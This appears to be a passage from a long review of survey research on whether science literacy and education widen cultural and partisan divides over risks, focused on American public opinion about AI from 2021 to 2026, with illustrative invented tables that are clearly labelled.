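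The evidence that science literacy does not widen the political gap on the calm topics is weaker than it looks in the table. Drummond and Fischhoff had answers from 2,058 people on evolution but only 835 on genetically modified food. Their estimate of the widening for food is close to zero, but its margin of error is about as large as the effect they found for evolution. For nanotechnology, they estimate a slight narrowing, so an undetected widening is less likely. The climate result comes from only 141 people and would be weak evidence by itself, but larger surveys have found the same thing.

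Drummond and Fischhoff also offer an explanation that does not involve defending a group, and their data cannot rule it out. Education may raise people's confidence faster than their knowledge, so that educated people hold their existing views more strongly. This would not push liberals and conservatives apart on a topic where they start with the same opinions.

The results for trust in science differed from those for knowledge. On all six topics, people with more confidence in the scientific community were more likely to accept the scientific view. Drummond and Fischhoff found no clear sign that this link differed between political or religious groups in the cases they could test.

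### A technology that few people had heard of

Until recently, AI was new to most of the public, as nanotechnology was in December 2006, when more than 80% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) ran an experiment to see how opinion might develop as people learned more about nanotechnology.

About 1,500 participants read a brief neutral description of nanotechnology and then compared its risks with its benefits. About 350 others read the same description and two short paragraphs before answering. One paragraph listed benefits, such as stronger materials and new treatments for disease, and the other listed possible dangers, such as particles that are harmful to inhale and monitoring devices too small to see. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits)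 to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

| | Description only | Description and balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| All participants | 2.66 | 2.65 |

Among people who read only the description, the two groups did not differ significantly. Among those who also read the balanced information, the groups were 0.24 points apart, although the overall average had hardly changed. The effect is small, and it reached the usual 5% threshold on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it tests only for a change in the predicted direction.

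Earlier polls had found that people who knew about nanotechnology liked it, and some researchers inferred that the public would come to like it over time. Kahan and colleagues found the same correlation. Among participants who saw only the description, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about mad cow disease, private guns and gay marriage, and reading about nanotechnology can't have caused that. Individualists were more likely both to have read about nanotechnology and to worry less about risks in general. For the same reason, surveys in which people who know about AI view it more favorably don't establish that knowledge causes the favorable view.

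The experiment fits poorly with the idea that people divide only when a position signals group membership. Most participants cannot have known what their group thought about a technology they had barely heard of. Their general attitudes to industry and regulation were apparently enough to divide them. The experiment shows that information can create a gap, but because Kahan and colleagues did not measure science literacy, it does not show whether the gap is wider among people who know more science.

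Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, concluded from this and two related experiments that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and genetically modified organisms, though they added that conflict was not inevitable. Five years later, nanotechnology was among the six risks in Kahan's survey that did not divide the public. So was genetically modified food, although he and Rejeski had used genetically modified organisms as an example of a technology held back by political conflict.

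Part of the reason may be that people seldom see the information that would divide them. In *Contested science*, a study of how people change their minds after seeing evidence, 11.9% of participants became more extreme in their existing view on climate change, compared with 8.8% on nanotechnology. This difference is much smaller than the contrast in the national surveys, although the study tracks each person's movement from their own starting point, not the distance between cultural groups. The result still suggests that a topic with little public conflict can polarize people in an experiment without dividing the public, perhaps because no party or movement keeps the argument going.

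### Immigration in Italy

Most of this research comes from the United States, where two parties dominate politics. Savadori, Dickson and colleagues tested the idea in Trento, in northern Italy, in spring 2019 (*The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy*). They asked 551 residents 13 questions about immigration and averaged the answers on a five-point scale. They measured worldview with Kahan's statements instead of asking about party, because some Italian parties combine left-wing and right-wing policies. Participants also took tests of numeracy, basic economics and science.

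On all three tests, the gap between the worldviews was wider among people who scored higher. For science literacy, the published coefficients imply a gap of about 0.4 points among people who got five of the ten questions right and about 0.8 among people who got all ten.

In Savadori and colleagues' results, the gap in views on immigration grew with scores because egalitarian communitarians with higher scores viewed immigration more favorably. Hierarchical individualists held nearly the same views at every score, although Savadori and colleagues write in their abstract that those with higher scores were more concerned. Pew's climate survey found a similarly one-sided pattern, in which only Democrats expected more harm as their knowledge rose.

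Only 27% of the people invited took part, and one city is weak evidence about Europe as a whole. Immigration is also partly a question of values, so it is not clear what view well-informed people should converge on. Still, the result is evidence that amplification can occur outside the United States on a bitterly contested issue. Kotz and colleagues' climate data from eight other countries are harder to reconcile with the theory, because the left-right divide there did not grow with education.

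### What the theory predicts for AI

None of these studies covered AI, so any prediction has to come from the theory. The earlier equation helps distinguish the possibilities. The invented numbers below show the gap in concern between egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical individualists.

| State of the issue | Gap at low science literacy | Gap at high science literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontested | 0 | 0 |
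| Becoming contested | 0 | 0.8 |
| Contested | 0.8 | 1.2 |

If the dangers of AI are uncontested, people with different worldviews should be about equally worried at every level of science literacy. The most science-literate people might also agree more closely than others, as they seem to on nanotechnology. There is less reason to expect this closer agreement on AI than on genetically modified food, because it requires settled evidence, and specialists disagree about how dangerous advanced AI will be.

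If AI risk is contested, people with different worldviews should disagree about it even when they know little science, and disagree more when they know a lot, as they do about climate change. A survey would then show both a main effect of worldview and an interaction between worldview and science literacy.

While an issue is becoming contested, the gap should appear first among knowledgeable people. Those who follow public affairs closely learn early what each side is supposed to believe, and others learn later or not at all. If b1 and b3 in the equation are both -0.2, for example, the gap is -2 × (-0.2 + 0.2) = 0 at low science literacy and -2 × (-0.2 - 0.2) = 0.8 at high. Kahan does not state this prediction, but it follows from his account together with Drummond and Fischhoff's suggestion that better-educated people are more likely to know when their community has chosen a side. The prediction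 depends on attention to politics, which a quiz about electrons and antibiotics measures poorly, so a good survey would measure both political attention and science literacy.

Researchers relying on a single survey could easily mistake one of these states for another. A gap of zero at low literacy might only mean that people who know little science gave careless answers. Repeated surveys would be more convincing, because the theory implies that the gap should later spread to people with lower scores.

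The theory is less definite about which side will be more worried. In another of the nanotechnology experiments that Kahan and Rejeski describe, when the text emphasized consumer goods, individualists saw more benefit in nanotechnology, while egalitarians and communitarians saw more risk. The pattern reversed when the text emphasized monitoring pollution. AI has at least as many uses as nanotechnology, so egalitarians and communitarians may be more worried if people think of it as a product of big business, and individualists may be more worried if people think of it as a tool for government regulators.

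### Whether any result could count against it

One objection is that the condition makes the theory impossible to disprove, because researchers could call an issue contested whenever the gap grows with literacy and calm whenever it does not. *Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus* (Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges a related problem, which is that public conflicts over risk are rarer than earlier versions of the theory seemed to predict. Antagonistic meaning is meant to explain why they are rare, but it cannot do so if the conflict itself is the only evidence of that meaning.

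The objection applies only if researchers use the survey result to decide whether an issue is contested. They can avoid this by measuring the issue's political meaning separately. They could ask people which party worries more about AI. If most have no idea, or if their guesses are evenly split, then views about AI do not yet signal which party someone supports. Researchers could also track whether politicians and partisan news outlets take opposite sides. Neither measure depends on how concern varies with science literacy.

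With such a measure, the theory could fail in two ways. There would be strong evidence against it if most Americans could say which side fears AI, and the sides did differ, but a large survey found the gap no wider among people who know more science. The survey would have to be large because the 2012 climate study only just detected the effect. There would also be evidence against the theory if the gap grew with science literacy but hardly anyone could say which side believed what. Differences in prior beliefs and trusted sources would then explain the gap better.

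Experiments offer a more direct check, because researchers can change what an issue means to people and measure the effect. Kahan describes one in which American and British participants judged evidence of global warming. Those who had first read about limits on carbon emissions were more polarized than a control group. Among those who had first read about plans to study geoengineering, the use of technology to counteract warming, the polarization dissipated. Kahan's explanation is that geoengineering appeals to people who admire human ingenuity, so they could accept the evidence without betraying their values.

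The Zika researchers did the reverse and attached a political meaning to a disease that few people had firm opinions about. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Framing by political advocacy groups may jeopardize public understanding of Zika*, one group of participants was less worried about the virus after reading a story about illegal immigration than after reading a plain public health story. These experiments support the claim that a risk's meaning affects how people judge it, but they are not evidence that changing the meaning makes science literacy widen the gap, which is the part of the theory the surveys are supposed to test.

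The theory is much less useful for predicting which risks will become badges of group identity. The nanotechnology forecast was hedged enough to fit the result whether or not the public divided, and an appeal to chance and political strategy can explain any outcome after the fact. For AI, the fairest test would be to establish how partisan the issue is before examining whether knowledge widens the divide.

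## Whether worldview and party divide beliefs about AI risk

Science literacy can amplify a disagreement about AI only if one exists or is beginning. In 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about AI. In the summer and fall of 2026, Democrats were more worried, by 5 to 24 percentage points depending on the question. A few years earlier, Republicans had been more worried. Party is also a poor guide to cultural worldview on this subject, because values that lead people toward the same view on climate change seem to lead them toward opposing views on AI.

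### Cultural worldviews

For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. They measured individualism and egalitarianism with statements adapted from Kahan's. They also measured general risk aversion, and they measured techno-skepticism by agreement with statements such as "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable".

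Participants read a short definition of AI and then answered five questions on five-point scales. The questions were whether AI would benefit them personally, whether it would benefit society in general, whether it should be used, whether it should be "carefully managed", and whether the government should regulate it.

More individualistic people saw more benefit for themselves in AI and were more willing to see it used, as they are with most technologies. More egalitarian people were also more willing to see it used, although they tend to be suspicious of new technology. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have expected automated systems to weaken social hierarchies they dislike. Surprisingly, risk-averse people were also more supportive of AI, while techno-skeptics were less supportive.

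The result for egalitarians matters because of how the two worldview scales combine. On climate change, hierarchy and individualism both go with less concern, so the widest gap is between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians. If individualism and egalitarianism both go with support for AI, those two groups each have one value that favors the technology and one that does not. Suppose that each value raises or lowers support by 0.2 points, an invented figure. Support, measured from the average, is then:

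| | Individualist | Communitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | +0.4 | 0 |
| Hierarchical | 0 | -0.4 |

The results of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarian individualists and hierarchical communitarians would disagree about AI, as they did about marijuana and prostitution in the 2013 survey. The two groups that disagree about climate change, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians, would agree about AI, so a researcher who compared only those two would find no divide. This is an inference, because O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analyzed the two values separately and did not compare the four groups.

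To see how much the values matter, they compared a statistical model that let all four traits influence attitudes to AI with one that did not. The table shows how much of the variation in each answer each model explained.

| Attitude | Without the four traits | With them |
|---|---|---|
| I will benefit from AI | 13% | 27% |
| Society will benefit from AI | 11% | 26% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 9% | 24% |
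| The government should regulate AI | 8% | 20% |
| AI should be used | 46% | 47% |

The traits at least double the explained variation for every question except whether people want AI used. They add almost nothing for that question because both models already predict it from people's answers about benefit.

These figures exaggerate the role of cultural worldview because they include techno-skepticism, and people who think technology is dangerous unsurprisingly view AI less favorably. In the 2012 climate survey, by contrast, the two worldview scales alone accounted for nearly all of the 30% of variation that the model explained. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also didn't ask how dangerous people think AI is, and someone can expect to benefit from a technology while fearing that it will eventually do harm.

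### When conservatives were the warier side

In the same survey, conservatives were less willing than liberals to see AI used, even though individualists were more willing. But conservatives were more supportive than liberals of AI that predicts where crime will happen and of AI-controlled weapons.

Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, asked more directly about risk. In their first study, 400 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks rated, from 0 to 100, how risky it is to rely on AI and how comfortable they would be doing so. They gave both ratings for AI in medical tasks such as diagnosis, for driverless cars, and for AI in general. The table shows how their answers varied with social conservatism after adjustment for age, gender, income and education. A coefficient of 0.22 means that people one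 standard deviation more conservative rated the risk 0.22 standard deviations higher on average.

| | Perceived risk | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tasks | 0.14 | -0.13 |
| Driverless cars | 0.22 | -0.19 |
| AI in general | 0.08 (not significant) | -0.15 |

Castelo and Ward call conservatism a strong predictor of aversion to AI, but the effects were small. On its own, conservatism explained 5% of the variation in the perceived risk of driverless cars, 2% for medical tasks and about 0.1% for AI in general. The question about AI in general comes closest to what people usually mean by AI risk, and its link with conservatism was too weak to distinguish from chance. All the participants had reasons to worry, because they had just read a warning that AI might take jobs, outgrow human intelligence and start to manipulate or hurt people.

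Larger national surveys also found more concern on the right. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in everyday life makes them feel "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025).

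The gap between the parties had closed by June 2025. Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Mahoning Matters, a local news site, gives the Democratic figure for 2023 as 46%, which puts Republicans at around 60% that year. The share who were more concerned than excited therefore rose by about 5 points among Democrats and fell by about 10 points among Republicans.

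The national average barely reflects this partisan shift. Pew Research Center found that 52% of U.S. adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The big rise in national concern, from 38% to 52%, came between 2022 and 2023, when Republicans were still the more concerned party.

Pew's question measures a balance of feelings about everyday AI. Someone who loves using a chatbot but fears a catastrophe in twenty years might well answer "equally concerned and excited". But a survey that asked about risk itself also found little difference between the parties. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin-Madison gave 2,519 American adults a description of AI and asked, "How risky do you think artificial intelligence will be for society?" *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* reports that 48.7% of Democrats,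 49.5% of independents and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the top two of five levels. The parties were nearly as close on benefits, with 27.1% of Democrats and 29.0% of Republicans in the top two levels.

In 2025, party had almost no main effect on worry about AI. The result was the same for two different questions asked four months apart.

### Worry by party in 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of largely the same people, one in February and March 2026 and the other, of 1,320 adults, in June and July. The table shows what percentage of each party, including people who lean toward it, gave the more worried or critical answer.

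| Question and answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years will be negative | 41 | 36 | 5 |
| Its impact on children's safety online will be negative | 66 | 57 | 9 |
| Its impact on personal privacy and data security will be negative | 74 | 65 | 9 |
| Its impact on employment and jobs will be negative | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| Its impact on environmental protection and sustainability will be negative | 58 | 37 | 21 |
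| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| Oppose new data centers in your area | 69 | 54 | 15 |

With samples of this size, a gap between the parties has a margin of error of about 7 points. The 5-point gap on AI's overall impact could therefore be due to chance, though there was a 7-point gap in the same direction in the spring. The gaps on jobs and the environment are too large to be due to chance.

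The parties differ most over AI's effects on subjects that already divided them. A Democrat who worries about the environment already has a reason to dislike an industry that builds data centers that use a lot of electricity. The spring survey found Americans most hopeful about medical research, where 57% of each party expected AI to have a positive impact.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a similar result from a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. They differed more on whether limiting environmental harm should be a priority. Losing control of AI, the danger most specific to the technology, seems to be one of the least partisan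 concerns.

Other questions from that September produced larger partisan gaps. In the same poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll for *The Economist*, reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI risks "very serious".

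The 24-point gap in the YouGov poll is the largest on any question about risk itself, and it is hard to reconcile with a gap of under 2 points in Wisconsin eleven months earlier. Opinion may have changed in between, but polls taken in the same week also differed. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken the same week as YouGov's, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans said they prioritize safety over innovation in AI. The parties can't have been both 24 and 7 points apart on the same belief within a few days, so the questions must be measuring different things.

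The questions differ in how strong a feeling they require. People who answer "very serious" feel strongly, and plenty of Republicans may think the risks serious without going that far. People choosing between safety and innovation only have to say which matters more, so someone mildly worried will pick safety. Intensity doesn't explain everything, though, since similar shares of Democrats (22%) and Republicans (19%) in the Annenberg summer survey expected AI's overall impact to be "very negative". People may also have come to associate the phrase "AI risks" with one side, but none of these polls tested that.

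Even the 24-point gap is small compared with the gap on climate change. In Kahan's 2014 survey, liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans with average science comprehension were 60 points apart on whether human activity causes warming. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the climate figure leaves out moderates. Still, a majority of Republicans say AI is moving too fast, and no comparable Republican majority appears in the climate data.

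### Policy, companies and the president

Some of the widest gaps are on questions that aren't about danger. Four in five Democrats told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 58% of Republicans, but their answers depend on both how dangerous they think AI is and how much they like regulation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found as early as 2021 that conservatives saw less benefit in AI than liberals did and were less willing to see it used, yet were also less willing to have the government regulate it.

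In the Wisconsin survey, Democrats and Republicans rated AI equally risky, but 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported federal funding for research that involves AI. Democrats were apparently more comfortable with federal spending, whatever they thought of the technology. A researcher who used support for regulation or funding to measure beliefs about AI risk would mistake what are mostly older disagreements about government for a partisan divide over AI's dangers.

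Answers to questions about regulation also depend on who is in power, because people who distrust an administration tend to doubt its ability to regulate anything. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew data reported by The Next Web (2026). In a headline from a February 2026 survey, Pew described the pattern as a shift, with Democrats *now more skeptical than the GOP* of the government's ability to regulate AI.

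Democrats and Republicans are even further apart on Trump's handling of AI policy. In the poll of likely voters, 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of it, but the two groups were only 7 points apart on whether safety matters more than innovation.

The partisan gap in views of some technology companies has widened quickly. In the annual Axios Harris Poll ranking of the reputations of America's 100 most visible brands, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. In the 2026 poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

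Anthropic was an exception, with a partisan gap of only 1 point. The company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That could have lost it the goodwill Republicans now feel toward other AI companies. The gap could also have been small because many respondents knew little about the company. Either way, the partisan gap in 2026 varied among companies that sell AI, which it might not have done if the parties simply disagreed about the technology.

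### Beliefs about who wins and loses

The 16-point gap on jobs could mean that the parties have different theories of what AI does to the economy. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about their "causal beliefs", such as whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive, and whether consumers will gain or lose.

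*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) uses latent class analysis, a method that infers underlying groups from patterns in people's answers, and identifies four groups. Complementers think AI will enhance what workers can do, while substituters think it will replace them. Skeptics doubt that AI will have the effects people promise, and uncertains have not made up their minds.

The groups wanted different policies. Substituters were more likely to support automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and even restrictions on immigration, which don't address AI but might also protect jobs. More generally, people who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses to ones that help workers adapt. Borwein and colleagues report that these beliefs already polarized voters along party lines and conclude that politicians could easily exploit the division.

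Their result need not conflict with the equal concern across parties that Pew and the Wisconsin researchers found in 2025, because people can be equally worried about AI for different reasons. One voter may fear for her job and another for her children, yet both would give the same answer to a question about overall concern.

The timing is a bigger complication, because YouGov collected the data in November 2023, when Republicans were still more concerned about AI than Democrats. The study is good evidence that beliefs about AI were connected to politics before either party had paid much attention to the subject, but weaker evidence about which party's voters hold which beliefs now. Magistro and two colleagues plan to track the beliefs with four surveys of 2,000 people over 18 months, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*.

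### Why the parties changed places

If concern about AI comes from cultural values, it should be fairly stable, because people rarely change their views on hierarchy and individual freedom within two years. Values alone therefore can't explain why Republicans' 15-point lead in concern disappeared between 2023 and 2025.

Worldviews could explain a shift in attitudes toward AI if AI came to mean something different. In 2021, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues gave participants a definition of AI that mentioned diagnosing skin cancer and blocking spam email. By 2026, pollsters were asking about data centers and job losses. Views of nanotechnology had shifted in a similar way depending on which uses a text emphasized. If AI now looks like a project of very rich companies, the same values that made egalitarians welcome it in 2021 could make them wary today. Repeating the 2021 survey would test this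 explanation. If it is right, the link between egalitarianism and support for AI should now be negative.

Another possibility is that voters follow their party's leaders. *Partisan Elites as Culprits?* (Bisgaard and Slothuus, 2018) used a survey that followed people over time and a randomized experiment, and found that messages from party leaders substantially shaped how partisans saw economic conditions, beyond the effect of partisans' own biases. If leaders can change what their voters believe about the economy, they can presumably also change beliefs about AI, which most voters understand less well.

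Republican leaders have taken a side on AI policy. They tried twice to stop states from regulating AI, and when that failed, Trump signed an order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national framework (Toscano and Stone, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring Republicans. The change in company reputations and the drop in Republican concern both fit this account.

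But Republicans have not followed their leaders on policy. The share who think the government has done too little to regulate AI was 53% in the spring of 2026 and 58% in the summer. Their opposition to new local data centers rose from 39% to 54% over the same four months, while Democratic opposition rose from 57% to 69%. If voters were simply copying the White House, Republican opposition should have risen more slowly than Democratic opposition, if at all. Perhaps people follow a leader's cue on a distant question such as OpenAI's reputation but ignore it when someone proposes a data center near their home.

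Pew's party figures are from 2023 and 2025, so they don't show whether the change began before or after Trump returned to office. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that AI hardly featured in party platforms or in parties' social media posts in the United States and Europe. Any shift that took place while the parties said so little about AI needs an explanation other than party messaging. Some of it may have come from voters switching parties rather than changing their minds about AI. A voter who likes the technology industry and moved from the Democrats to the Republicans would raise average concern among Democrats and lower it among Republicans.

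Battiston and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps separate the content of a political message from the party behind it. In late 2024, they showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either no statement or one of three invented political statements about automation and AI, none of which had a party label. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and support for the technology, the pessimistic one promised to protect workers from it, and the balanced one combined the two.

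The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People's views also converged, because those who started out positive about the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, and those who started out negative responded more to the optimistic one.

The contrast with Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, in which balanced information pushed people with different worldviews apart, is encouraging but limited. Battiston and colleagues compared people with different prior opinions of the technology, not people from different cultural groups. Their statements also concerned jobs and the economy rather than catastrophe. The convergence might have disappeared if half the participants had believed that the pessimistic statement came from a party they dislike.

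An experiment could test whether people's opinions about AI risk come from their values or from party leaders. Researchers could measure people's worldviews, then show everyone the same warning about AI, attributed at random to a leading Republican, a leading Democrat or nobody. The name should matter little if values drive opinion, but a great deal if people follow their leaders, especially to those who identify strongly with a party. On the existing evidence, following leaders better explains views of AI companies and of the government, since those views changed with the presidency. For worry about the technology itself, neither explanation has passed a real test.

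### Whether worry about AI marks a side

Polls can find a gap between political sides in worry about AI even if that worry hasn't become a sign of which side someone is on. Women in Castelo and Ward's study rated AI as riskier than men did, but people don't generally treat fear of driverless cars as a sign of being a woman.

None of these polls measured which party people think worries more about AI, which would be more telling, but in several that covered related questions, neither party had a clear advantage. In September 2026, 23% of adults told AP-NORC that they trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. Republicans had a small edge in a *New York Times*/Siena poll that month, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). Two weeks later, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For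 Control Of U.S. House* (2026) described independents as siding with Democrats on AI.

The president's own position is also unclear to his supporters. In the poll of likely voters, 63% of Democrats said Trump prioritizes innovation most in AI, while 3% said safety. Among Republicans, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure. 42% of Republicans also had no opinion on his handling of AI policy, although 2% or fewer were unsure about his performance as president.

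Democrats thus seem to have a clearer idea than Republicans of Trump's position, and they disapprove of it. This may be a sign that the issue is becoming contested. If so, Republicans who learn their party's position should become less worried than Republicans who haven't heard it.

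## Whether knowledge and education widen the divide over AI

No published study appears to have tested whether the gap between people of different worldviews or parties over how dangerous AI is grows with science literacy or numeracy. Several surveys and one experiment come close. None of them shows a widening gap, but most could not have detected one, because they measure education instead of testing science literacy or numeracy, or never analyze either one together with politics.

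### Surveys that stop short of the test

The nine risks in Kahan's 2014 survey did not include AI. The Cultural Cognition Project's *U.S. risk-perception/polarization snapshot* describes another national survey, in which the emerging technologies were nanotechnology and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms). People of different worldviews hardly disagreed about either. The project's online index lists more than 200 titles, on subjects as varied as vaccines and drones, and none mentions AI. Kahan may still have asked about AI in a long survey, since a single question would not necessarily show up in a title.

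A survey in Taiwan in February 2020 came closer, because it measured both knowledge of AI and political outlook. The 502 participants used everyday AI services such as spam filters but had never formally studied AI or worked in the field. They averaged 8.4 out of 16 on a quiz about AI and gave their views on eight referendum issues, including same-sex marriage and the death penalty. They also rated three statements about risk, including one that AI will threaten human society.

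More liberal participants saw slightly less risk from AI (standardized coefficient -0.12). Quiz scores had no significant link with perceived risk (0.09), although people with higher scores expected more benefit from AI (0.18). The researchers entered knowledge and politics into their model separately and did not estimate an interaction between them (b3 in the earlier equation), so their results can't show whether liberals and conservatives were further apart among people who knew more.

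The quiz also measured AI literacy, not science literacy, and some of its answers come close to opinions. Anyone who thought AI could already take over the world lost a point, and probably also rated AI as risky. And 79% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so there were few less educated people to compare them with.

### What a flat average can hide

The University of Wisconsin-Madison survey from October 2025 was five times as large and represented all US adults. It had no science test, but Eom and colleagues report several answers by education. The table shows percentages, and for risk and benefit it combines the top two of five answer levels.

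| | High school or less | Some college | Four-year degree or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be risky for society | 48.3 | 49.2 | 48.1 |
| AI will be beneficial for society | 20.8 | 26.2 | 27.8 |
| Support federal funding for AI research | 35.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 |

Educated people expected more benefit from AI and were much more willing to fund research on it, but they were no more or less likely to consider it risky.

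That conclusion would be premature, because Eom and colleagues report answers to the risk question by education and by party but not by both together. The invented example below has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans at each level of education, and its figures are the percentages who consider AI risky.

| | No degree | Four-year degree |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 48 | 52 |
| Republicans | 48 | 44 |
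| Both parties together | 48 | 48 |

The bottom row is as flat as the real data, even though the parties differ by 8 points among graduates and not at all among everyone else. If half the respondents had degrees, the overall gap between the parties would be 4 points. The survey found a gap of 1.7 points, but the sampling error on such a comparison is several points, so the survey doesn't rule out the pattern in the table.

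The overall result makes a much larger partisan gap among graduates unlikely. If Republican and Democratic graduates were 30 points apart and people without degrees did not differ by party, the overall gap would be 15 points, which the survey would have easily detected. But large differences could cancel out in the averages by party and by education if Republicans worry more than Democrats among people without degrees, while Democrats worry more among graduates. This is plausible because Republicans were the more worried party until recently, and graduates may have changed their minds first. Eom and colleagues could check by tabulating worry by party and education together, since they have both for each respondent.

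The same caution applies to other surveys in which politics seems not to matter. *What's scaring people about AI?* (Travis M.), a study of 16 concerns, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall worry. That could also happen if political alignment had opposite effects at different levels of knowledge and they cancelled out.

### Education, party and alarm in Pew's data

Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, analyzed answers from 5,255 American adults whom Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024. They used latent class analysis, the method Magistro used to group people by their beliefs about AI and jobs. Six of their nine questions were about specific dangers, including impersonation, misuse of personal information and job losses, and the other three were about excitement, trust and regulation.

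| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer about the six dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned |
| Concerned pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned |
| Moderate skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned |
| AI ambivalent | 10.6% | No typical answer, but the most trust in AI |

Education barely predicted which group a person belonged to. Each step up a six-level education scale multiplied the odds of being extremely alarmed, rather than a concerned pragmatist, by 0.99, with a margin of error from 0.95 to 1.05. Even at the top of that range, going from the lowest level of education to the highest would raise the odds by only 28% (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28).

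Politics mattered slightly more, but in two directions at once. Republicans had 1.20 times the odds of Democrats of being extremely alarmed, while each step to the right on a five-level ideology scale multiplied the odds by 0.90. For a Republican who is two steps to the right of a Democrat, these effects nearly cancel:

1.20 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.97

Rafe and colleagues did not test whether the effect of party varied with education, and the Wisconsin figures don't show this either. When the researchers repeated the grouping separately for Republicans and Democrats, they found very similar groups in each party. Supporters of both parties therefore seem to have had much the same range of attitudes to AI in 2024.

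The people most alarmed about AI also thought that speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel were bigger problems in their communities. Rafe and colleagues count this as support for the cultural theory of risk that Kahan's work builds on, but the support is weak. They measured worldview only by party and ideology. And according to the theory, people are selective about which dangers they fear, whereas those who worry about both AI and speeding may simply worry more in general.

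### Using AI at work and fearing for jobs

Education can also create a difference between the parties that has little to do with politics. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans in the Gallup Workforce Panel, which surveys American workers, said they used AI frequently at work in the first quarter of 2026. The gap was no longer statistically significant once Bloom and Makridis accounted for education, and it reversed when they also accounted for occupation and industry.

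An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 40% of graduates and 20% of other workers use AI frequently, whichever party they support, and that half of Democratic workers have degrees but only a quarter of Republican workers do. The party averages are then:

Democrats: 0.50 × 40% + 0.50 × 20% = 30%

Republicans: 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20% = 25%

The parties differ by 5 points even though a Democrat and a Republican with the same education are equally likely to use AI.

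Through 2025, Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in how much risk they saw of AI displacing jobs. By the first quarter of 2026, a gap of 4.2 percentage points had opened, and differences in education and occupation did not account for it. Bloom and Makridis suggest that the parties' beliefs about AI may be starting to diverge faster than their use of it.

This is evidence of a new main effect of party, not of amplification. Accounting for education means comparing Democrats and Republicans with the same amount of schooling, which doesn't show whether the gap is wider among graduates than among other workers. If half of workers had degrees, a 4.2-point gap could mean 4.2 points in both groups, or 8.4 points among graduates and none among the rest. One would expect the second pattern while an issue is becoming contested, if graduates pay more attention to politics. A gap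 that opened within months is a good place to look for that pattern, and a panel that already records party and education would make it fairly easy to check.

### Reading data on how well AI performs

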